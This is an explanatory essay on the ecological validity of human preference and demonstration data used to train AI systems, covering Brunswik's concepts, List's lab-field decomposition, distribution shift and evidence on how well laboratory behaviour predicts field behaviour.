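# Ecological Validity of Human Data Collected in Artificial Settings for Training AI

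## What is recorded from people and what ecological validity means

Developers train AI systems such as chat assistants and household robots partly on records of what people judge, do and choose. Many of these records come from settings built for collecting data, such as an annotation tool, a simulator or a laboratory. Ecological validity is how closely the behaviour recorded there matches behaviour in the setting the data is meant to inform. For a trained system, that setting is deployment, where people use the system for their own purposes.

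A paid annotator, whose job is to judge, label or write examples for training, reads a stranger's question and two answers, picks one and goes on to the next item. The person who asked the question gets one answer and has to act on it, for example by deciding whether a rash can wait until Monday. In the human evaluation for *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students paid by the hour compared pairs of answers to questions from a discussion platform. A language model had written one answer and a real user the other, and the students said which they would prefer to like or endorse. The researchers recruited regular users of such platforms, but the students didn't need to have wondered about any of the questions beforehand.

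### Three kinds of data

In a preference comparison, an annotator judges which of two outputs is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs as the annotators would. The usual reason for collecting comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert also writes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular language models, while many newcomers use judgements by other AI models instead of human data.

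A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, and the system learns to imitate it. The person may write a model answer to a prompt or steer a robot arm to fold a shirt.

Researchers also record the choices people make in experiments and how they go about a task, and use these records to train human-behaviour models, which predict what people will do. Such a model can stand in for users while another system trains, or help that system infer what somebody wants. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, tries to simulate the preferences of individual judges. Its 32 evaluators were professional annotators from an in-house team. They worked through ten practice items, made their judgements on their own laptops, and then explained their reasoning while watching a replay of what they had done. These records show how trained annotators judge in the study's tool, but not whether the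 same people would judge that way as customers.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Chat assistants typically learn from human feedback in three steps. First, annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts the policy (the system seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability) to make similar answers more probable. Second, the policy produces several answers to each prompt, annotators compare them, and the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. Third, the developer adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the policy from the first step. This also trains the policy towards any errors in the score.

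The second step commonly rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A to a given prompt. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is one half. If A leads by 1, it is about 73 percent, and if A leads by 2, about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Much information about the annotators' judgments has been lost by then. For instance, annotators may have marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the mark to a choice of A or B.

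The formula has no term for the setting, which includes who was choosing, what they knew, how long they had and what depended on the choice. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73 percent of the time, while people who had to rely on the answer would choose A only 40 percent of the time. The annotators' choices imply that A scores 1 point higher than B, while the users' choices imply that it scores about 0.4 lower. A reward model fitted to the annotators' choices learns the higher score for A, and the quality of the fit would not reveal the problem. One could write the score as r(A, s), with s for the setting, but if every comparison comes from the same setting, the data cannot separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the setting.

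How often the two percentages differ, and by how much, is an empirical question. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how to ask it.

### Brunswik's cues

The term comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who trained in Vienna and later taught at Berkeley. People can't perceive distance or age directly, so they rely on cues that are each right some of the time. Brunswik called the correlation between a cue and the property it indicates the cue's ecological validity. His *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) reported early figures from Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student who had measured photographs in a popular magazine. The height of a point in the picture correlated at about .6 with its real distance from the camera, and its brightness at only about .2. The figures came from 12 pictures, and Brunswik expected them to change.

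*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* uses the example of guessing a stranger's age to distinguish ecological validity from "cue utilization". The ecological validity of a cue, such as grey hair, is how closely it tracks real age, a definition that has nothing to do with laboratories. Cue utilization is how closely the observer's guesses follow the cue. The two can differ because people rely on poor cues and overlook good ones.

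Brunswik used another term, representative design, for experiments. He wanted researchers to sample situations from the environment they meant to generalise to, just as they sample people from a population. The standard methods of the day did not do this, and Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, use an experiment on judging size to explain the problem. If the researcher keeps every object at the same distance, a larger object always casts a larger image on the retina, so no one can tell whether the observer is responding to the size of the object or of the image. If the researcher instead crosses every value of one variable with every value of another, the correlations that people have learned to rely on disappear, and some of the combinations may never occur in nature.

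Brunswik tried representative design himself in a study of size perception. Over four weeks, an assistant followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random intervals, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Brunswik counted 174 such situations and analysed 93. Her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about .99, but Brunswik pointed out that the largest object was some 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over so wide a range an error of three or four times hardly affects the correlation. He also conceded that the study had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time", and few psychologists followed his example.

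His student Kenneth Hammond continued the argument for decades. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, accused psychologists of a double standard. To find out how well people judge character, they would recruit hundreds of judges but show them only one or two people to judge, then draw a conclusion about judging people in general. Preference data can have the same problem. A dataset that one firm collects through one interface under one set of instructions samples only one recording setting, even if it holds a million comparisons.

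Researchers still use representative design. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies it to testing apps that tell people how urgently they need medical care. The test cases come from real situations so that age, for example, keeps its natural connection with the risk of disease.

### The looser sense, and Hammond's objection

Today most researchers use "ecological validity" to mean whether what happens in a study carries over to life outside it, which is closer to representative design. Hammond blamed the shift on an unknown person who had used the term casually some 25 years before, but it is older than that. In a footnote, Orne (1962) defined the term as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations" and credited the idea to Brunswik.

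Hammond complained, in part, that the new usage took a term with an exact meaning and confused it with another of Brunswik's concepts, representative design. Researchers who had ignored representative design ended up demanding it under the wrong name. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, answers that both uses are legitimate, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. For example, in preference data, length is a cue to the quality of an answer. If longer answers are usually better in the comparison set but usually no better in deployment, annotators who rely on length will judge well in the annotation tool, but the same habit will mislead anyone who uses it in deployment.

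Hammond's other complaint is harder to answer. People who call a study ecologically valid tend to mean that it resembles the "real world", which Hammond thought an absurd concept because nobody had said what properties the real world has. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge et al., 2020) describes a similar dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike had timed cats escaping from puzzle boxes, and a critic named Mills said that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, researchers now use the term "ecological validity" as a requirement to tick off in their own work or as a way to attack other people's.

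Holleman and colleagues argue that researchers should name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". That seems right, and researchers can do so while keeping the term "ecological validity". Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist, was already close to this position in the 1970s. He held that a laboratory room is a good place to study how children behave in strange surroundings but a poor place to study how they behave at home. Likewise, a dataset's ecological validity can be judged only for specified users and purposes, and the same dataset may match one deployment well and another badly.

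Ecological validity is easy to confuse with external validity, which is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, tasks and situations generally. Suppose ten annotation firms on three continents all find that annotators prefer longer answers. The finding holds across firms, but it might not hold for somebody reading on a phone in a pharmacy. If it doesn't, and the system is for that person, the finding has low ecological validity.

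Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotation has it, since people readily answer even when they hold no opinion. The problem can also arise with sincere annotators. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed in their posts with the labels other people gave. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A more lifelike annotation tool would probably not help much, because a stranger's label records how a post reads rather than what the writer felt. Clicks in a live product come from deployment itself, but they may still be a poor measure of whether the product helped the user.

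### Language interfaces in 2020

Some AI researchers took up the term before chat assistants were common. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) criticised research on interfaces that let people book a flight or query a database in ordinary language. It argued that a sound project starts by finding people who would benefit from such an interface, records them doing the task, trains a model on the recordings, and then has people from the same group try the result. The recording step is circular, because the developer wants data from deployment but can't deploy a system that doesn't exist yet. The long-standing workaround is a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the machine and turns the user's requests into database queries or other commands. The wizard's actions then serve as demonstrations.

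Most benchmarks of the time fell short of this, and de Vries and colleagues sorted the failures into five kinds. The most telling is leaving out the prospective users. VQA, a large set of questions about pictures, was intended partly to help blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, gathered photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions nearly always began with "what", 21 percent required reading text in the image, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Models of the kind built for VQA did poorly on them.

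Scripts caused a different problem. MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, gave each participant a written list of what to ask for, and some participants typed the list back almost word for word, including a request for a place that "should be in a type of hotel". The script supplied only one fallback, so no hotel search could go past two attempts. Other benchmarks generated sentences from a grammar instead of using people's own language. One such question is whether a man's sibling married one person, influenced three members of a film crew and also influenced a certain director. Others recorded real conversation about an artificial task that nobody needs an interface for, such as finding a hidden object in a picture through yes-or-no questions. Even the benchmarks that took real questions from search-engine logs kept only one question per user, although in one small study of people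 querying a database, 36 percent of questions depended on what had come before.

De Vries and colleagues argue mostly by example. VizWiz gives some evidence of how much a departure from ecological validity harms the trained system. For the other kinds of departure, they show that the data look unnatural, but not how much worse the trained system becomes. Their advice was correspondingly modest. They recommended building small, realistic test sets first and continuing to train on cheaper data where necessary. One of their premises, that language interfaces play only a limited role in daily life, no longer holds. Lambert describes how applications now ask their own users to choose between two answers during ordinary use, so prospective users are no longer hard to find.

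In a strict Wizard-of-Oz study, users must believe that the machine is real, because people adjust their language to whoever is listening. De Vries and colleagues doubted that anyone in 2020 would believe it, given how long a human wizard takes to reply. They therefore decided not to count it as a deviation if participants knew the machine was simulated, while admitting that strictly speaking it is one.

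## How a recording setting can change what people do

A participant who knows that the machine is simulated is in a different situation from one who doesn't, even if every word on the screen is the same. Economists have a similar worry about whether choices made in a laboratory carry over to shops and workplaces. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, sets out a simple model of how the laboratory differs from those settings. The model concerns economic experiments rather than training data, but it splits the setting into parts that a researcher can change one at a time.

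### Payoff and image

In the model, a person choosing an action weighs both its ordinary payoff, such as money or convenience, and its moral or social image, meaning how it looks to an observer or to the person's own conscience.

U = (1 − w) · payoff + w · image

U is how attractive the action is overall, and w (List's ψ) is the weight on image, between 0 and 1. The central assumption is that w rises when people know a researcher is studying them, so they give up some payoff for a better image.

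Suppose someone who wants a refund for a train ticket can choose between a short answer and a long one. The short answer is worth 3 units more in payoff because it saves time, and the long one is worth 5 units more in image because choosing it seems diligent. Image has weight w, and payoff has weight 1 − w. If w is 0.2, the person chooses the short answer, because its weighted advantage is 2.4 and the long answer's is 1. If w is 0.5, the person chooses the long answer, by 2.5 to 1.5, although neither answer has changed.

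An annotator has no ticket to refund and usually earns the same whichever answer she picks. The difference in payoff is therefore close to zero, and image determines her choice at almost any w. List makes the same point about surveys and adds a binary variable to the model for whether the payoff is real. If the payoff is hypothetical, image determines the choice, because "one cannot make pride hypothetical by labelling the dollars hypothetical".

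The usual example of observation changing behavior is the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger. In standard laboratory versions, 60 to 80 percent of people give something. In a version where they had first earned the money and were fully anonymous, over 95 percent gave nothing. Because that version changed two things at once, the drop doesn't measure the effect of observation alone. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a cleaner comparison. When the experimenter could no longer tell who had given what, the share of people giving at least $3 out of $10 fell from 46 to 16 percent. The paper also cites data from other researchers that cast doubt on this result. Observation plausibly makes people more generous, but the size of the effect is unsettled.

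The model also doesn't specify which option makes a person look better. This is obvious when people decide whether to give to strangers, but not when annotators choose between two answers about a train ticket. A researcher would have to find out whether annotators think choosing the longer answer makes them look careful.

### Three switches and four designs

List describes any experiment by the position of three switches:

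- Population: do the participants come from the group the researcher wants to learn about, or are they whoever was easy to recruit?
- Environment: do they face their normal options and stakes, or a task that the researcher constructed?
- Awareness: do they know that somebody is studying them?

People who know about a study can also refuse to join it. In the model, a person agrees if the fee and the expected benefit, minus the time and trouble, are worth at least as much as whatever else they could be doing. Volunteers therefore differ from refusers, often in ways that no questionnaire records. Many online studies advertise "nationally representative" samples, which match the census on traits such as age and education. This matching doesn't solve the problem, because a 35-year-old graduate who signs up for paid studies may differ a good deal from one who never would.

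The switches define four designs, which Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, had introduced two decades earlier.

| Design | Participants | Environment | Aware of the study? | What still separates the result from the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Convenience sample, often students | Constructed | Yes | Population, environment, awareness, participation |
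| Artefactual field experiment | Target group | Constructed | Yes | Environment, awareness, participation |
| Framed field experiment | Target group | Natural | Yes | Awareness, participation |
| Natural field experiment | Target group | Natural | No | Nothing |

A decision task on a paid online platform counts as a laboratory experiment with an unusual convenience sample, or as an artefactual field experiment if the researcher recruits the target group, for example doctors through a medical society. An A/B test, in which a company randomly shows customers different versions of its product, is a natural field experiment. By the same logic, ordinary annotation is close to a laboratory experiment. It is closer to an artefactual field experiment if the developer invites the product's own users into the annotation tool. If the developer instead records those users, with their consent, as they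 do their own tasks, it is closer to a framed field experiment.

Harrison and List listed six factors, including the stakes, the rules of the task and the information people bring to it, and the environment switch combines several of them. In annotation, it would cover the screen layout, whose question the annotator is answering, and whether the answer has consequences for them.

### The decomposition

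List writes the gap between a laboratory result and the reference value as a sum:

laboratory estimate − reference value = population + environment + awareness + participation

The reference value is what a natural field experiment would find for the same target group in its normal surroundings. It describes what people do when nobody is studying them, but whether an AI system should learn that behaviour is a separate question.

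The formula is for treatment effects, meaning the difference some change makes to what people do, such as how much more donors give when a sponsor matches their gifts. Preference data consist of shares instead, such as the percentage of annotators who choose the longer answer. List does not apply the formula to shares, so using it for them is an adaptation. The arithmetic still works, but the setting can distort a share more easily. If being watched makes every donor give $2 more, with or without a sponsor, the $2 disappears when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. A share involves no such subtraction, so a setting that gives the right treatment effect could still give the wrong share.

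For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias toward longer answers among the common errors in preference data. It also notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. The figures below are invented.

| Who chooses, and where | Prefer the longer answer | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the annotation tool | 70% | |
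| Real users in the same tool | 64% | 6 points (population) |
| Real users within their own task, aware of the study | 52% | 12 points (environment) |
| Real users within their own task, unobserved and unselected | 45% | 7 points (awareness and participation) |

The gap is 25 points, enough to turn a clear majority for the longer answer into a minority. Replacing the annotators with real users would remove only 6 of those points. An analysis of 86 meta-scientific studies, cited by List, gives some reason to expect this pattern in practice, since results varied more with experimental design and analysis method than with the population.

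The last step changes both awareness and participation, since people who don't know about a study can't decline it. To split the 7 points between them, a researcher would need to see how the people who agreed to take part choose when they don't know they are being studied. If 48 percent of them prefer the longer answer, awareness accounts for 4 points and participation for 3. Levitt and List describe roughly this kind of data from a sports-card show. List had invited dealers to a laboratory experiment, and some declined. Later, buyers working for him approached dealers from both groups on the show floor without saying that it was research. The dealers who had declined treated the buyers less generously than those who had accepted, although the estimates were imprecise.

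### Why the order matters

The split in the example, 6 points for the population and 12 for the environment, depends on changing the people first. Suppose the researcher had instead changed the environment first by asking the annotators to bring their own tasks, and 66 percent of them still preferred the longer answer, perhaps because they reward thoroughness out of habit. The environment part would then be 4 points (70 to 66) and the population part 14 (66 to 52). The total would still be 18 points, but most of it would now come from the population instead of the environment.

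This happens whenever the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares it to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If one ingredient has to get all the credit for the pleasure, which one gets it depends on which was added last.

Students in laboratory auctions tend to overbid and so suffer the "winner's curse", where the winner is whoever overestimated the value most. Replacing students with professional bidders helped only when the format matched the auctions the professionals knew. In an unfamiliar laboratory format, they suffered the curse too.

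List's formula has no term for such interactions. The four parts add up because each design in the sequence starts from the previous one, which fixes the order. But the utility equation gives reason to expect interactions, because w multiplies image, and image depends on the environment in the full model. Being watched should therefore matter more in a task where one option makes a person look much better than the other. Levitt and List's earlier model also allowed for interactions, and they called the extent of these interactions an open empirical question.

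One remedy, recommended in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), is to average over every possible order. In the example, this gives 10 points to population and 8 to environment. The method treats the factors evenly, but it requires a result for every combination of switches, and each added switch doubles the number of results needed. It can also mislead a developer who can make only one change, because bringing real users into the existing tool would remove 6 points of the gap, not the 10 the average assigns to population.

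Most developers will not have the intermediate results. They may know only that annotators in the tool prefer the longer answer 70 percent of the time and that consenting users at their own tasks do so 52 percent of the time. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses the same problem in development economics, using trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for differences in lending conditions. Data on more borrowers in each country would make each country's average more precise but would not add a comparison between countries.

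They propose stating an assumption and reporting the range it allows. If the developer assumes that the effects of population and environment add up to the 18 points and that neither exceeds 15, each must lie between 3 and 15. That range is wide, and it still depends on the two not interacting, but in this example they do.

### Different cases or different responses

A gap between two settings can also arise because different cases come up in them, even if people respond to each case in the same way. This is called covariate shift, whereas response shift is a change in how people respond to the same case.

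Both can be at work within the 12 points that the example assigns to environment. Suppose half the questions in the annotation tool ask for an explanation and half ask for a quick fact. Real users in the tool prefer the longer answer for 84 percent of the explanations and 44 percent of the quick facts, which averages to 64. In their own tasks, only 30 percent of their questions ask for an explanation. If they responded to each kind of question as they did in the tool, the share would be

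0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 44 = 56 percent.

Covariate shift therefore accounts for 8 of the 12 points. The actual share is 52 percent because users working on their own tasks also have a weaker preference for longer answers, choosing them for 80 percent of explanations and 40 percent of quick facts. This response shift accounts for the remaining 4 points.

Reweighting can correct only the first part. The developer counts each comparison about a quick fact 1.4 times and each comparison about an explanation 0.6 times, so that the mix matches deployment, and the estimate moves from 64 to 56 percent. The second part remains because people made every choice in the data while using the tool. A reward model trained on the reweighted comparisons would still learn the preferences of 84 and 44 percent.

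*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses the same distinction to decide how to repair a model. Its example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether people have a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and was 70 percent accurate there but 61 percent accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developer may have to collect new data in Maryland. New data may also be needed for groups missing from the West Virginia data, because reweighting can't add them.

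A third option is to record more about each case. If the tool had noted whether the person asking was in a hurry, some of the response shift might turn out to be covariate shift, which reweighting could correct. Reweighting works only for things that vary within the data, so if everyone using the tool knows that somebody is recording them, it can't correct for the effect of knowing that.

Reweighting has worked poorly even between settings that researchers tried to keep alike. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They used each site's result to predict the others', adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. Their 95 percent prediction intervals missed the results too often, and sometimes missed more often than unadjusted intervals.

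More encouragingly, they also found that the response shift between two sites, measured on a suitable scale, was usually no larger than the covariate shift, so the differences a researcher can see give some idea of the size of those they can't. But these sites were all following the same procedure as closely as they could, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases. Moving from an annotation tool to everyday use changes the procedure itself, so the response shift could be far larger than the visible differences suggest.

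### From one field setting to another

Even a natural field experiment measures behavior in only one place and time. List imagines a retailer that runs such an experiment on its customers in Atlanta in 2026. The result has none of the four distortions, but it may still be wrong for Phoenix in 2030. Generalizing to other places and times is a separate problem that every kind of study faces.

*From Local to Global* (2019) used a natural experiment on fertility, repeated across many countries and years, to test how well results from some settings predict the result in another. The prediction errors depended more on the wider context than on the traits of individuals. A developer who matches the users of an old product to those of a new one could therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about the new product.

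AI products make this harder because the system keeps changing. The 45 percent in the example comes from people reading one model's long answers, and the next model's answers might be better organised or more padded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which they expect a finding to hold. For the 45 percent, that would include which version of the model wrote the answers.

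## How well laboratory behaviour predicts behaviour outside

Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring the lab-field gap, the difference between behaviour in a laboratory or other artificial setting and behaviour in everyday life. Psychologists report a correlation of about .7 between the two settings, and economists report one of .14. These figures differ mostly because the two groups correlated different things.

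### Sign, size and rank

Suppose a laboratory experiment finds that people give €2 more to a charity after seeing photographs of its work. The experiment predicts the sign of the effect outside the laboratory if the photographs also raise donations there, and the size if they raise them by about €2. It predicts rank if the people who gave most in the laboratory also give most outside. Size can also be compared for plain amounts and shares, such as the average donation or the percentage of people who give anything.

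Laboratory behaviour can predict some aspects of behaviour outside but not others. If everyone gives €3 less outside, the laboratory correctly shows who gives more than whom but overstates how generous they are. If showing people photographs raises the average gift by €2 in both settings, but different people are generous in each, the laboratory correctly predicts the effect of the photographs but not who will give more.

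The psychologists' correlation of .7 is calculated across topics, such as aggression or leadership, and compares each topic's average laboratory effect with its average field effect. The economists' correlation of .14 is calculated across individual people who took part in both settings. Neither correlation measures whether field values are as large as laboratory values, because halving every field value would leave it unchanged.

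### Effects in psychology

Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman published the best-known estimate in 1999. They compared 38 pairs of laboratory and field averages from 21 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies of one topic. They found a correlation of .73 between the laboratory and field averages, and concluded that the psychological laboratory had been "discovering truth, not triviality". Some pairs still differed widely. Ingratiation, or trying to make oneself liked, improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but worsened them by 0.07 in the field.

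*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the analysis on a larger scale. It reviewed more than 1,100 papers and drew 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. With one outlier removed, laboratory and field results correlated at .71, almost the same as in the earlier analysis.

That figure doesn't show how widely the comparisons varied. Mitchell expressed each effect as a correlation, and the average was .17 in both settings. The mean difference between a laboratory effect and its field counterpart was .01, but the standard deviation of the differences was .18. So laboratory effects matched field effects on average, but on a typical topic the two could differ by as much as the average effect itself. The effect changed sign between the laboratory and the field in 30 of 215 comparisons, or 14 percent.

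Laboratory and field results agreed most closely in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work. The correlation between them was .89 over 72 comparisons, and only 2 of 71 effects changed sign between the laboratory and the field. In social psychology, the correlation was .53 over 80 comparisons, and 21 of the 80 effects changed sign. Without the workplace studies, the overall correlation drops to .55.

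This is partly because social psychologists mostly study small effects, and a small effect changes sign more easily than a large one, as Fradera (2012) points out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* Across all subfields, 22.7 percent of small laboratory effects changed sign in the field, against 2.6 percent of large ones. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since a noisy estimate of a small effect can land on either side of zero. But effect size doesn't explain everything, because among medium-sized effects alone, the correlation between laboratory and field results was .84 in workplace psychology and .57 in social psychology.

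On Mitchell's fitted lines, a laboratory effect of .50 corresponds to a field effect of roughly .43 in workplace psychology and .35 in social psychology.

Within workplace psychology, laboratory studies of performance evaluation predicted field results less well than laboratory studies of other topics did. This is discouraging for preference data, because evaluating somebody's work is close to what annotators do. The breakdown by topic rests on few comparisons, though, and Mitchell advised caution in interpreting it.

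A more general reason not to rely on the .71 is that each comparison averages over many studies, so the quirks of any one procedure tend to cancel out. Mitchell objected that researchers were citing the 1999 result to support single new findings. A preference dataset from one recording setting is more like a single study, so its quirks are less likely to cancel out.

### The dispute in economics

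Levitt and List started the argument among economists in 2007. They held that five things besides money affect choices in the laboratory, and all five can be different outside: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who volunteers, and how much is at stake.

In the laboratory part of List's experiment with sports-card dealers, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. On the show floor, where the dealers didn't know about the study, the price a buyer offered was only weakly related to the quality of the card. Dealers there supplied high quality only when the buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

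The economist Colin Camerer replied by comparing six closely matched pairs of laboratory and field studies, and found no replicated evidence that laboratory data fail to generalise. But Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, note that his standard of agreement changed from pair to pair. He counted one pair as agreeing because the effects had the same sign, another because the estimates were similar in size, and another because people who were more generous in one setting were modestly more generous in the other. The six pairs together therefore don't show whether laboratory and field results generally agree in sign, size or rank.

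Coppock and Green collected 12 cases themselves and found a correlation of .73 between laboratory and field effects. Like Mitchell's figure, this correlation is across effects, not people. They warned that it might be misleading because researchers pair studies ad hoc and are selective about which results they report.

Camerer also argued that an experiment meant to uncover general principles need not predict behaviour in any particular setting. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, disagreed. A general principle ought to hold elsewhere, they said, at least in its direction. In their view most experiments promise the sign of an effect and not its size, and they used a simple model to show why the sign is easier to carry over:

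Y = f(X1, X2, …, XN)

For an experimental effect to have the same size everywhere, the outcome must change in a straight line with the variable the experimenter changes, and the effect must not depend on any other variable, including the setting. For the effect to keep its sign, it is enough that the outcome always moves in one direction as that variable rises and that no difference between settings reverses the direction. Levitt and List had already written that the sign of laboratory effects probably generalises, so the two sides hardly disagreed about it.

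Some effects found in the laboratory have nonetheless reversed in the field. In a Dutch auction the price falls until somebody accepts it, and in a sealed-bid auction everyone submits one hidden bid. Laboratory studies found that sealed-bid auctions raised more money than Dutch auctions, and a field study found the opposite. The price in the laboratory Dutch auctions fell by 0.75 to 2 percent of its maximum every second, while in the field it fell by about 5 percent a day. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in a laboratory by changing how fast the price fell.

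Charity auctions in which losing bidders also pay raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, because potential donors there could decline to take part.

Kessler and Vesterlund blamed these reversals on the design of particular experiments. They knew of no case in which the disputed differences between laboratory and field, such as scrutiny, had reversed an effect. That may be a fair defence of laboratories, but it is little help to a developer, who would get the direction of the effect wrong whatever the cause. The charity auctions are especially worrying because annotators are there to compare answers, whereas a user who likes neither answer can close the window.

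The dispute has since become less heated, but the evidence has not settled it. Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, arguing that there were still too few field experiments linking the laboratory to everyday settings to support strong conclusions. List now rejects the idea that field experiments discredit laboratory ones.

### Do the same people give?

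The evidence that people keep their rank relative to one another across settings is much weaker. Levitt and List cite research from 1928 in which the people who cheated in one situation were not the people who cheated in another. They also cite a study that compared the same people's donations inside and outside a laboratory. People who had never given to the charities gave them 60 percent of the money they had in the experiment.

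*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) pooled the studies that had compared the same people's behaviour in laboratory games and outside the laboratory. In these games, people divide or invest small sums, and their choices are used to measure generosity, trust or cooperation. Only 39.7 percent of the reported correlations were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14.

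A correlation that low is almost useless for predicting which of two people will give more outside the laboratory. If both behaviours follow a bell curve, the person who gave more in the laboratory will also give more outside about 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent accuracy of a coin toss.

They also ran an experiment, whose design they had described in a working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015). Participants came in on three days of one week. On the first day they answered questions about 20 kinds of helpful behaviour, such as carrying a stranger's belongings, on the second they played seven games, and on the third they did an unrelated task. As they left, they encountered one of five situations the researchers had arranged, in which they could give money or help somebody. How participants played the games did not significantly explain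 what they did in these situations or what they said they had done in the past.

It is not obvious which behaviour social preference games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals. Of these, 34 named real-life settings where the games were expected to apply, 46 settings in all, ranging from charity and taxation to the choice of tattoos. With so many settings, researchers can dismiss a missing correlation by saying the game was never about that behaviour, or think up a reason for a correlation after finding it. AI developers have less room to do this because they usually know which product the data is for.

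### Four games and a collection bucket

The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?* reports that Mitchell advised psychologists to recreate as much of the field as possible in the laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested how much this helps by choosing one field situation in advance and making a laboratory game more like it one step at a time.

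The study had 440 participants, mainly current and former students at one university. They visited the laboratory twice, a few days apart. At the end of the second visit they received €15 in notes and coins and left one by one through a campus square where groups often collected money for good causes. A woman holding a charity's collection bucket asked each of them for a donation and recorded the amount. A few weeks later the participants received an email about volunteering from an address unconnected to the laboratory, and the researchers scored their interest by which links they clicked.

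Most participants had played a version of the dictator game on their first visit, deciding how much of about €5 to give away. One group played both Game 1 and Game 2, and separate groups played Games 3 and 4. Each game kept the changes made in the one before.

| Game | What changed | Gave nothing | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
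|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard game: the recipient is another participant | 25% | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | The recipient is a charity | 15% | €2.24 | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Participants earn the money first | 47% | €1.34 | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 4 | They give in person, to a woman with a bucket | 40% | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The standard game accounted for 4 percent of the variation in donations in the square, and Game 4 accounted for 43 percent. Nine personality and empathy scores together accounted for 7 percent.

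Most of the rise came when participants had to earn their €5 by typing sequences of characters into a computer. People had given more when the experimenter simply handed them the money. Those who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 in Game 2. When participants earned the money, 47 percent kept all of it, much closer to the roughly half who gave nothing in the square.

Replacing the other participant with a charity did not improve the prediction, although it made the game look more like the situation in the square. The average gift rose by more than half, and fewer people gave nothing. Making an annotation task more realistic in one respect could also fail to improve prediction if another artificial feature still drives the choices.

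The experiment doesn't establish how much each change contributed, because Wang and Navarro-Martinez always added the changes in the same order. The last increase, from about 0.58 to 0.65, is small enough to be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 people.

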